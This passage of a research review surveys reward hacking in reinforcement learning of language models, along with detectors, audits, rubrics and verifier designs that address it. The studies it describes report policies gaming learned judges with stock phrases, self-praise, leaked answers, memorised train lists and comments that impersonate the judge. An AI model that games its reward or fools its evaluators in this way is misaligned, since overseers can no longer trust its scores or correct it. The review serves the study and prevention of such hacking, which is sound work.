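But random errors are not always mild. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under them, and misreadings in Arunkumar and colleagues' task pushed policies below their starting point. In that task, the errors affect individual features before the program calculates F1, so the size of the resulting mistake depends on what the explanation cites. Random errors in reading an explanation don't produce the simple reward noise that J describes.

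The settings of the training algorithm matter too. In *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026), El Mansouri and colleagues found that random reversals lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, the models in that study were trained with a KL penalty and without the usual clipping, and restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

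Even where the distinction works, a trainer may not be able to apply it in advance. A learned verifier's errors are usually systematic, since its score depends on the text, but the policy can reach only some of them. Huang and colleagues' untrained verifier had obvious weaknesses that no policy exploited, and half of Li and colleagues' policies never developed the failure seen in the other half.

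### The runs side by side

The table collects the main runs. Percentages are test accuracy unless the entry says otherwise.

| Study | Policy and task | Verifier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Rules | 55.0%, no hacking seen |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Rules, then untrained 1.5B generative model | 57.3%, no hacking seen |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Rules, then fine-tuned 1.5B generative model | 55.6% at best, collapse after about 450 iterations |
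| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Rules, then xVerify-3B-Ia (discriminative) | Reward within 0.004 of the oracle's for 550 steps |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, general science | Rules, then general-verifier (generative) | 45.0%, against 41.4% with rules |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, general science | Rules, then fine-tuned 1.5B generative model | 35.9%, hacking after about 200 steps |
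| Arunkumar and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, explaining access decisions | Sufficiency program | True reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, explaining access decisions | Program with an LLM judge as reader | True reward rose from 0.731 to 0.865 |
| Li and colleagues | Small policies, MATH | Qwen3-30B yes/no judge | 5 of 10 runs collapsed |
| Li and colleagues | Small policies, GSM8K | Qwen3-30B yes/no judge | 3 of 10 runs collapsed |
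| Li and colleagues | Small policies, MATH and GSM8K | Qwen3-30B after fine-tuning against attacks | No collapse in 10 runs on each |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mixed questions | Qwen2.5-72B judge | 94.26% of outputs became one opening phrase |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B judge, scores from 1 to 5 | Fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without regularisation |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 1.5B model, GSM8K | Process reward model | Fell from 71.1% to 31.2% |
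| Plesner and colleagues | Programming problems | 4B model | Best reward 0.704, against 0.871 with a 30B verifier |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Rules, with rewards reversed on 40% of questions | 72.0%, against 75.9% without noise |

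## Can the reward record reveal or correct hacking?

Two hypothetical training runs on physics problems use the same classifier, prompts and random seeds, and produce identical responses, reward curves, gradients and final parameters. In both, the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 90%, and the share of accepted responses without units rises from 10% to 60%. The designers of run A don't need units, so every accepted response is correct and correctness rises from 50% to 90%. The designers of run B do need them, so correctness falls from 45% to 36%.

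Moya and colleagues use pairs of runs like these to prove what a trainer cannot learn from the record of a run. They define the record to include every prompt, response and verdict, the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, and anything a program could compute from them. It excludes only information about correctness that doesn't come from the verifier.

### What a complete record leaves undecided

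Let R(x, y) be the verifier's verdict and c(x, y) the true label, with 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Moya and colleagues again assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, so c ≤ R. Many labellings satisfy this condition, because it requires only that every rejected response be labelled wrong. Accepted responses can have either label.

Training uses R but not c. Two runs that differ only in c therefore draw the same first prompt, sample the same response, receive the same verdict and make the same update. The same is true of every later step, so the two runs produce identical records.

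**Detection (Proposition 4.1).** An alarm computed from the reward record goes off in both runs or in neither, so if it catches the hacking in run B, it also raises a false alarm in run A. If the monitor makes random choices, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

**Identification (Proposition 4.2).** Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. Take any labelling c_1 under which the policy produces both correct responses and accepted errors, and swap the labels of all accepted responses:

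c_2(x, y) = R(x, y) − c_1(x, y)

In the physics example, this gives a run C whose designers forbid units. A monitor makes the same prediction about a given response in runs B and C, so it must be wrong in one of them. Its error probabilities in the two runs add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more.

**Control (Proposition 4.3).** Suppose a controller tries to reduce accepted errors without identifying each one. It computes a correction u from the record and adds it to the reward gradient g, so that dθ/dt = g + u. It succeeds if the probability of accepted errors, p_H, falls and the probability of correct responses, p_G, does not. Answers without units must therefore become less likely in run B, where they are the accepted errors, but not in run C, where they are the correct responses. Both runs receive the same update, so no controller can succeed in both.

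More data from the same verifier would not help, because every further verdict would be the same in both runs. Changing the regularisation doesn't help either. In one bandit experiment, Moya and colleagues applied gradient regularisation and judged the same sequence of policies under two swapped labellings. With no penalty, every recorded update met the conditions for success under one labelling and none did under the other. With the strongest penalty, the other labelling was favoured, but fewer than a quarter of the updates met the conditions under it. With an intermediate penalty, no update met them under either labelling.

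The propositions rule out a guarantee that covers every compatible labelling, including absurd ones, but a monitor may still work on some tasks. Anyone can see that "Thought Process:" doesn't answer a geometry question because they know what the question requires, and that knowledge excludes the labellings in which the response is correct. Dropping the assumption that the verifier accepts all correct responses would not make such a guarantee possible, since it would only add labellings for the guarantee to cover.

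A working detector must therefore use an assumption or outside information to rule out some labellings. Two recent detectors do this in different ways.

### Measuring reasoning effort

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less reasoning than solving the problem. Their method, TRACE, cuts a response's chain of reasoning at several points and forces the policy to answer immediately. On mathematics problems, it samples five answers at each cut and averages their proxy rewards. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of this average against the fraction of reasoning kept. The score is about 0.9 if forced answers go from no reward to full reward at 10% of the reasoning, and about 0.1 if this happens at 90%.

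TRACE flags a response if its score exceeds the average for the policy before reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on planted loopholes. In the mathematics tasks, the prompt contained the right answer disguised as a problem number, or the verifier accepted any negative number. In the programming tasks, the prompt contained a solution, or the verifier accepted any program containing the word "else". A response counted as hacked if it earned reward only through the loophole. To label responses, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one or rescored the response with a sound verifier.

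For a 3-billion-parameter policy trained on leaked mathematics answers, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0, the maximum, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the full reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. On coding tasks with leaked solutions, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1. The written reasoning often looked sound because the policy had generated it to fit an answer it already had.

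TRACE measures only the policy and the faulty verifier, so its scores would be the same if the labels were swapped. Its information about correctness comes from assuming that early success indicates a shortcut and that the initial policy does not hack. Both assumptions can fail. A policy that has become good at a type of problem may reach the answer early and keep writing, which raises its TRACE score even though its answers are right. If the initial policy already uses leaked answers, the threshold is too high and TRACE misses later hacking.

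The method also works only when the policy writes reasoning that can be cut. With the "else" loophole, the smallest coding policy stopped writing reasoning, so the researchers had to leave that policy out. A policy that sends an LLM judge only an opening phrase would pose the same problem, although this collapse is easy to see in the text.

The researchers also grouped responses by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups. The model correctly described the leaked problem numbers, but the researchers had already told it in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the start of the question. The test is therefore weak evidence that the method can uncover an unknown loophole.

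### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares responses by the parameter change each would cause. Its method, GRIFT, computes the gradient of a response's log-probability given the prompt. To save computation, it computes the gradient only for small sets of parameters added to the five layers where the model's internal representation changes most. GRIFT then compresses the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random projection and scales the resulting vector to length 1 to produce the response's fingerprint.

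A clustering algorithm then divides the fingerprints into two groups. GPT-5.3, standing in for a human expert, reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group. The researchers treat the group with more genuine solutions as non-hacking and score every other response by its distance from the two centres.

On multiple-choice logic questions, where a policy can guess the answer and invent the reasoning, GRIFT's F1 was about 80%, compared with about 60% for TRACE and about 40% for a language model reading the reasoning. On code with leaked solutions, the scores were about 80%, 60% and 10%, respectively. GPT-5 produced the labels for the logic questions, so the logic results measure agreement with another learned judge.

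The fingerprints are part of the record, and swapping the correct and wrong labels would leave both groups unchanged, so the groups alone can't identify which responses are hacked. Doing so requires the 32 judgements and the assumption that hacked and genuine responses fall into different groups. That assumption becomes less reliable as hacking spreads. When more than 90% of responses were hacked, GRIFT's F1 dropped because the algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. GRIFT is therefore better suited to detecting hacking in its early stages than to confirming a collapse.

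The judge was too lenient. At one checkpoint on the code task, it labelled every response it read from the better group genuine, but only 59% of that group passed the test with a wrong hint. This may be partly because responses near the centre are more often genuine than the rest. The method still worked because the judge only had to identify the better group, which it did at every reported checkpoint. A trainer who used its verdicts to estimate the share of hacked responses would have badly underestimated it.

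The researchers also used the detectors to repair policies. They stopped training before hacking became dominant, sampled new responses, kept those with accepted answers and filtered out suspected hacks. They then fine-tuned the policy on the remaining responses. The table shows accuracy on responses that did not depend on the leaked answer.

| Training | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Data without leaks | 48.4% | 36.5% |
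| Leaked answers, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Leaked answers, stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Then fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Then fine-tuned on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Then fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% |

Stopping early accounts for most of the recovery in mathematics. On code, only GRIFT's selection improved on the policy stopped early, and it still fell far short of training on clean data. Neither detector was tested on a policy trained against a learned classifier, whose errors may not involve a leaked answer or an obvious shortcut.

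Adding either detector's score to the reward would also change what the score measures. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores would train a policy to delay its shortcut until the end of the reasoning, but they did not test this.

### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues use audits to find the true label of an accepted response, correct or incorrect, for instance by having an expert check it fully. Their projected audit correction uses these labels to change the training update in four steps.

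1. Audit each accepted response with a known probability ρ.
2. Estimate h = ∇p_H, the direction that makes accepted errors more likely fastest. Each audited error contributes ∇ log π_θ(y | x) / ρ, and every other response contributes zero. The average over all n sampled responses is an unbiased estimate of h, because the weight 1/ρ makes up for errors that nobody audited.
3. Remove the part of h that lies along the reward gradient g:

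   h_⊥ = h − [ (g · h) / ‖g‖² ] · g

4. Add a step against what remains, with strength λ:

   dθ/dt = g − λ · h_⊥

Since h_⊥ is perpendicular to g, the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance is currently growing. When the verifier accepts every correct response, acceptance is p_G + p_H, so any probability the correction removes from accepted errors goes to correct responses.

The three-response policy from the gradient-flow analysis shows the effect of the projection. Suppose the correct response and the accepted error each have a probability of 0.4 and the rejected response has 0.2. With the logits in that order,

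h = (−0.16, 0.24, −0.08)

g = (0.08, 0.08, −0.16)

h_⊥ = (−0.20, 0.20, 0)

Moving against h_⊥ raises the correct response's logit, lowers the error's logit by the same amount and does not change the rejected response's logit. Moving against h would also raise the rejected response's logit, so acceptance would grow more slowly.

Theorem 5.1 gives conditions under which this works. The audits must cover every accepted error that the policy produces, and the correction must outweigh the verifier's push towards errors. Let D be an upper bound on that push, measured as the growth rate of the log-odds of errors against correct responses. Let κ be a lower bound on ‖h_⊥‖² / p_H. The hacked share q then satisfies

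q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + [ D / (4λκ) ] · (1 − e^(−λκt))

The effect of the initial hacked share fades exponentially, but constant pressure from the verifier can keep some errors in place. A stronger correction leaves fewer errors.

### Results on the digit task

The researchers tested the correction on the digit task, where ordinary GRPO had reduced correctness from 30.5% to 2.2%. The table shows average correctness over five runs after 20 rounds, with and without the projection in step 3.

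| Accepted responses audited | With projection | Without projection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| Half | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| A quarter | 95.2% | 96.1% |

With projection, the researchers performed an average of 292.6 audits per run when they checked every accepted response and 72.0 when they checked a quarter. Accepted errors made up 1.7% of responses with full auditing and 4.4% when a quarter were audited. Correctness was lower with half of the responses audited than with a quarter, but results varied by several points between runs, so this is little evidence that auditing fewer responses improves correctness.

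The projection made learning faster but did not improve the final result. On a separate set of prompts with full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it. By then, acceptance had fallen below its starting level in four of the five runs without projection, but it later recovered, and those runs ended with slightly higher correctness on average.

Full auditing gives the trainer the true reward, since every rejected response is known to be wrong. Subtracting h from g without projection and with λ = 1 is then ordinary training on correctness, because ∇p − ∇p_H = ∇p_G. The high score with full auditing is therefore expected. The result with a quarter of the labels is more informative, but Moya and colleagues did not compare it with simpler uses of the same labels, such as replacing the verifier's reward on each audited response.

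### Wrong audits and scarce audits

The theory assumes that audits are always right. Suppose instead that an auditor misses a fraction m of accepted errors and wrongly condemns a fraction f of correct responses, at random within each group. The expected estimate of h becomes

(1 − m) · ∇p_H + f · ∇p_G = (1 − m − f) · h + f · g

The projection removes the part along g and leaves (1 − m − f) · h_⊥. Random mistakes therefore weaken the correction without reversing it, as long as m + f is below 1. Without projection, the mistakes would also leave a term that opposes acceptance.

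Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because if an auditor always approves a certain kind of error, the correction treats those responses as correct. It takes probability from the errors the auditor recognises and can move some of it to the errors the auditor misses. The verifier and auditor together form a stricter but still imperfect verifier, and the argument behind Proposition 4.3 applies to the responses that both accept. A language model used as an auditor might miss the same errors as the classifier, especially if the two come from the same model family or were trained on similar data.

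Incomplete audits also cause trouble when their gaps are systematic. On the digit task, each accepted response had the same chance of an audit, but in the bandit experiments, Moya and colleagues used fixed audit sets. When those sets covered only a small part of the errors, the final probability of the errors remained high. An audit that skips very long responses, for example, could let the policy keep making errors there undetected.

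The classifier also rejects some correct answers. If the policy loses these faster than it gains accepted correct answers, total correctness can fall even while accepted errors become rarer.

Whether the method is practical may depend on how many labels it needs. A digit-task run sampled only 320 responses, and a short program could check them all. Huang and colleagues' mathematics policy had generated about 3.7 million responses when its training reward diverged from the oracle's. If the verifier accepted half of them, auditing a quarter of those would have taken about 460,000 labels.

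Auditing one accepted response in 1,000 would take less work but give a noisy estimate. A batch of 8,192 responses with half accepted would yield about four audits. If 2% of the accepted responses were errors, the audits would find an error in roughly one batch out of twelve, and that error would have a weight of 1,000 in the estimate. On the digit task, more than half of the accepted responses were errors at the start, so even the quarter audits found one or two per round. No published test covers rare errors, large models or human auditors.

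### An independent oracle, and what else to log

Measuring hacking takes far fewer labels than correcting it. The most useful figure to log beside the reward is the share of responses that an oracle not used in training judges to be hacked. Huang and colleagues exposed their policy's collapse by running their oracle on only 1,000 answers per checkpoint. Testing the verifier before training, as Arunkumar and colleagues did, can't replace this measurement, because the policy may later write responses of a kind the test didn't include.

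If an audit of n accepted responses finds that a are wrong, the estimated hacked share is a/n, and correct accepted responses make up an estimated p(1 − a/n) of all responses, where p is the share accepted. With 200 random audits and a hacked share of 10%, the standard error is about two percentage points. If 300 audits find no errors, a hacked share above 1% is unlikely at the 95% confidence level. These estimates do not include errors that the oracle misses. The team should also audit some rejected responses to see whether the verifier has started to reject correct answers.

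Audit labels used in training can't also serve as an independent measure of hacking, because the policy may learn to exploit the auditor. A team that uses projected audit correction needs a second set of checks, preferably from people or an exact program. If human checks are expensive, people could check a sample of the auditor's labels to estimate its miss rate.

Several other quantities are cheap to log and can show when to audit more closely:

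- **Responses and verdicts.** Full text exposes empty answers and repeated phrases, and a generative verifier's reasoning can show how it came to accept them. Saved checkpoints let the team test an earlier policy once it has found an exploit.
- **Scores before conversion.** Logits show whether scores are still rising among responses that the classifier already accepts. The share of groups with equal rewards shows how much of each batch still affects training.
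- **Length, KL divergence and gradient length.** Sudden changes accompanied some of the collapses described earlier. But in Wang, Joshi and colleagues' mathematics runs, response length and KL divergence followed similar paths whether or not the policy hacked.
- **Detector scores on a fixed sample.** A rise in TRACE scores or a new cluster of fingerprints can guide auditors towards suspicious responses. The team should report these targeted audits separately from the random ones, because they overstate the hacked share.

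## Do better classifiers or several criteria solve the problem?

Besides using detectors and audits to work around a faulty classifier, trainers can try to repair the score, either with a more accurate classifier or with a rubric, a written list of criteria that the classifier checks one by one. Rubrics are popular for tasks such as medical advice, which often have no single reference answer.

### A rubric still ends in one number

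In a rubric, each criterion k has a weight w_k, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The verifier returns g_k = 1 if it judges that the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine these verdicts into the reward

R = [ Σ_{w_k>0} w_k · g_k + Σ_{w_k<0} |w_k| · (1 − g_k) ] / Σ_k |w_k|

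R lies between 0 and 1, and GRPO treats it like any other reward. Keeping the criteria apart until the update would make little difference. Suppose the trainer computes a separate advantage A_k for each criterion and adds up the weighted gradients:

Σ_k w_k · A_k · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) = ( Σ_k w_k · A_k ) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

Every criterion in a rubric multiplies the same gradient, so a rubric changes how the response's weight is calculated but still gives the response a single weight. Only a method that gives different tokens different weights would avoid this.

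A score that combines several criteria can carry more information than a yes/no verdict. Ten equally weighted criteria allow 11 different scores instead of two. But 252 different combinations of five met criteria all give the same score of 0.5.

A weighted sum also lets an answer make up for being wrong by meeting easier criteria. Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine gives 0.4 for the right dose and 0.2 each for explaining how the drug works, listing side effects and advising the reader to see a doctor. An answer with the wrong dose that meets the other three criteria scores 0.6, while an answer with only the right dose scores 0.4.

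A hard gate prevents this by multiplying the whole score by 1 if the dose is right and 0 if it is wrong. The wrong answer now gets 0, and the bare correct answer keeps its 0.4. But a policy can still raise its average score by trading accuracy for extras. A policy that always gives the right dose and nothing else averages 0.4, while one that always includes the extras but gets the dose right only half the time averages 0.5.

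Giving the other criteria less weight limits how much accuracy a policy can trade for them. Suppose every correct answer scores between 1 − δ and 1, and every wrong one scores 0. A policy with accuracy a averages at least a(1 − δ), and a policy with accuracy a′ averages at most a′. The average score can therefore rise while accuracy falls from a to a′ only if a′ is above a(1 − δ). With δ = 0.1, the policy must lose less than a tenth of its accuracy for its score to rise. This bound assumes that correct and wrong answers are identified accurately, but in rubric training a learned verifier usually judges correctness too.

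### Weak and strong verifiers

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much a better verifier helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same responses against the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used for training.

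The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. On responses from the untrained policy, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92.1% of criteria in both fields. GPT-5 agreed only slightly more often, on 92.6% of medical criteria and 93.0% of science criteria.

The researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked at the criteria that the verifier credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. They counted a new credit as incorrect only if all three panel members rejected it, and they used the rubric's weights for each criterion.

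| Run | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong verifier | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's reward levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical task.

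The starting values overstate the hacking. The verifier often credits a new criterion only because it changed its verdict on a borderline case, so errors are common among newly credited criteria even when the policy isn't exploiting anything. The rise in the share is better evidence, although the share would also rise if the policy ran out of genuine improvements. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this complication by measuring the fraction of all criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but a stronger judge rejects.

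HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, gives firmer evidence of harm. The policy trained with the weak verifier reached its best score there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score was still rising at the end. Each configuration was trained only once.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 incorrect credits into three causes, using GPT-5.4 to describe each credit. All three causes are forms of excessive invariance. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 34.6%, the verifier credited something that the response only implied or left out. In the other 29.4%, the response mentioned a related idea or the general topic instead of the specific point.

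The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. The strong verifier distinguished many responses that the weak one had treated as equivalent, but it still missed the same kinds of detail.

### The self-internalisation gap

Running three expensive judges at every checkpoint is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no verifier. They show the policy the rubric C, sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and compute how likely the same policy would be to write those responses without seeing the rubric. The self-internalisation gap is the average of

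[ log π_θ(y | x) − log π_θ(y | x, C) ] / |y|

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The gap is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without help, what it would write with the rubric in front of it.

Within each of the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise for much of a run will often be highly correlated, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was no help in deciding when to stop training.

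The rubric supplies outside information about what the designers want. The method also assumes that the policy tries to meet the criteria as written when it sees them. The gap therefore can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself. With the strong verifier, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though the finished policies had become worse in ways the rubrics didn't cover.

### When the rubric leaves something out

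Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such faults by comparing the policy before and after training with the strong medical verifier. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's response on 78.4% of prompts when it judged overall quality without a rubric.

On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Responses had become longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

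The rubrics may explain why. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or forbid unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Over training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

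A better verifier still helped. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. But the best of the four policies won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with its own starting point.

The rising HealthBench score under the strong verifier doesn't contradict this, because about three quarters of HealthBench's weight also rewards including things. The rubric-free verdicts come from models too, and human readers might be less bothered by length. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the obvious fix of adding criteria that penalise false or irrelevant material.

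### A known bias added to a judge

The errors in that study arose naturally and were hard to separate. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) isolated one error at a time. A judge scored each response against its rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, explicit self-praise and a fixed output format. The rubric score without the bonus was the measure of quality.

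The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on an instruction-following dataset and a health dataset, with one feature per run. The policy hacked the reward in six of the eight runs. They think the feature was too rare in the other two for the policy to discover in time.

The table shows when hacking began. The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in successful ones.

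| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On each task, features that accompanied good work spread sooner. Egashira and colleagues' phrases with positive conditional advantage behaved similarly. Changing the size of the bonus did not change the order in which features spread. Once hacking had begun, most features spread quickly, but the output format took longer. When asked, Qwen3-4B produced that format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

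The bonus for self-praise also reduced the policy's ability. Training without the bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with it lowered the score to 36.1.

Rewarding self-praise is a fault of sensitivity rather than invariance. The rubric judge was the same with and without the bonus, so its ability to check the criteria did not prevent this fault. A trainer who replaced a weak verifier with a strong one would still need to check separately whether the new one rewards self-praise.

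Wang, Hao and colleagues used the runs to test a language-model agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. The agent could read the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the bonus. Its best version placed the start inside the researchers' reference range in four runs and missed that range by five and six steps in the other two. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

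### Averaging several verifiers

If one classifier makes mistakes, a trainer can average the scores of several. Coste and colleagues proposed this for RLHF in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. But Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

The limit comes from errors that the models share. Suppose each of m models makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is

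σ² · [ ρ + (1 − ρ) / m ]

If ρ is 0.5, ten models reduce the variance to 0.55σ², and no number of models can bring it below 0.5σ².

Judges share some errors but not others. Zhao and colleagues found short phrases that fooled many different judges, and averaging would not stop these. It should help against the attacks Bukharin and colleagues found, which transferred poorly.

Averaging several models' scores doesn't fully remove even an error that only one model makes. If one model out of five adds 0.5 for a phrase, the average still rises by 0.1, and GRPO can magnify that difference when the responses it compares would otherwise score the same. Using the lowest score would remove the bonus if the other four models scored the response lower. With yes/no verifiers, using the lowest score means requiring all of them to accept, which can reject many more correct answers. If each of five verifiers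 independently rejected 10% of correct answers, together they would reject 41%.

Repeated votes from one model help even less, because they mostly share systematic errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) averaged eight votes from the same judge for every response, and their baseline policy still learned to exploit the judge.

If one classifier in an ensemble distinguishes between responses that the others score the same, the ensemble does too. Otherwise, the ensemble only makes errors harder for the policy to find, since several classifiers must score a response too highly for it to earn the full reward.

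### Anchoring a learned score to a rule

Where a rule-based check exists, it can act as the hard gate. Tao and colleagues built a method called HERO that uses the rule to sort responses into accepted and rejected, and a reward model only to rank them within each group. Let s be the position of a response's reward-model score between the lowest (0) and highest (1) in its group. The reward is

−α + 2α·s if the rule rejects the response

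1 − β + 2β·s if the rule accepts it

With α = β = 0.05, rejected responses score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so the reward model can't make a rejected response score higher than an accepted one. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on 2,000 problems. "Easy" and "hard" refer to how easily a rule can check the answer. GPT-4o judged the answers on the hard tests.

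| Reward | Trained on easy: easy tests | Trained on easy: hard tests | Trained on hard: easy tests | Trained on hard: hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Rules alone | 58.3% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

The gate mattered as well as the extra information. When Tao and colleagues combined the same two scores in a plain weighted sum, the best of three weightings reached 58.7% on the easy tests and 61.4% on one of the hard tests, compared with 62.0% and 73.2% for HERO. Part of HERO's lead came from its prompt weighting, but it still scored 60.8% and 69.4% without it.

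A larger classifier added little. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one of 72 billion changed the two results to 62.8% and 71.4%.

Training with the reward model alone collapsed in a run on hard-to-check problems. The average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and close to zero by step 150. The same reward model caused no collapse on problems that a rule could check. The table's figures for the reward model alone presumably come from checkpoints before any such collapse.

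HERO distinguishes among the responses the rule accepts and among those it rejects, and it limits how much a misleading presentation can raise the reward. That limit weakens when the rule rejects every response to a problem, because the reward model alone then ranks them and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the small scaling factor α. HERO also ranks a correct answer below the accepted ones if the rule fails to recognise it, and it can't anchor the reward model's scores on tasks that have no rule.

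### Restating the task

For some tasks, another check is to restate the task in a logically equivalent form. An answer based on the right reasoning should still work. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* on puzzles in which a model is given descriptions of trains and has to find a rule for which ones go east.

In a simple case, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A policy can instead state that train0 goes east and train1 goes west. A verifier that checks only whether the answer gives each train the right direction accepts both answers.

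Renaming the trains and cars before checking fixes this. If train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, the rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it refers to a train that no longer exists. The new check separates the two answers, which the old check treated as equivalent. It also catches lists that look like rules but mention particular cars by name.

Across 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 gave 4 answers that passed the original check but failed the renamed one, and GPT-5 nano gave 368. GPT-4o and the other models that Helff and colleagues class as not trained with RLVR gave none. The link with RLVR is imperfect, because OLMo-3 32B was trained with it and also gave none. OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained with RLVR for longer, gave 13. The researchers had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models.

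A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. With the original check as the reward, the rewards from the two checks separated around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

That result covers only exploits that depend on names. An answer could instead describe every eastbound train by its full set of colours and lengths. Renaming would not affect this list, so both checks would accept it and it would not show up in the gap. A designer has to know which changes should leave the answer valid, and each restatement distinguishes only the classes of answer it was designed to distinguish.

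Helff and colleagues used programs as verifiers. A trainer with a learned verifier could try something similar by changing the names or numbers in a problem and checking whether the policy's method still gives the right result. But the classifier would still have to judge the new answer, and none of these studies tested whether it would do so reliably.

### Debate before the verdict

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge that had no reference answer. In the baseline, the judge read the solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. To give the judge more information, the debate version added a critic, which wrote an objection to the solution before the judge decided. The same policy wrote both the solutions and the objections. If the judge's votes gave the solution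 a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r.

The baseline policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The reward rose while accuracy fell, and the judge's own written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

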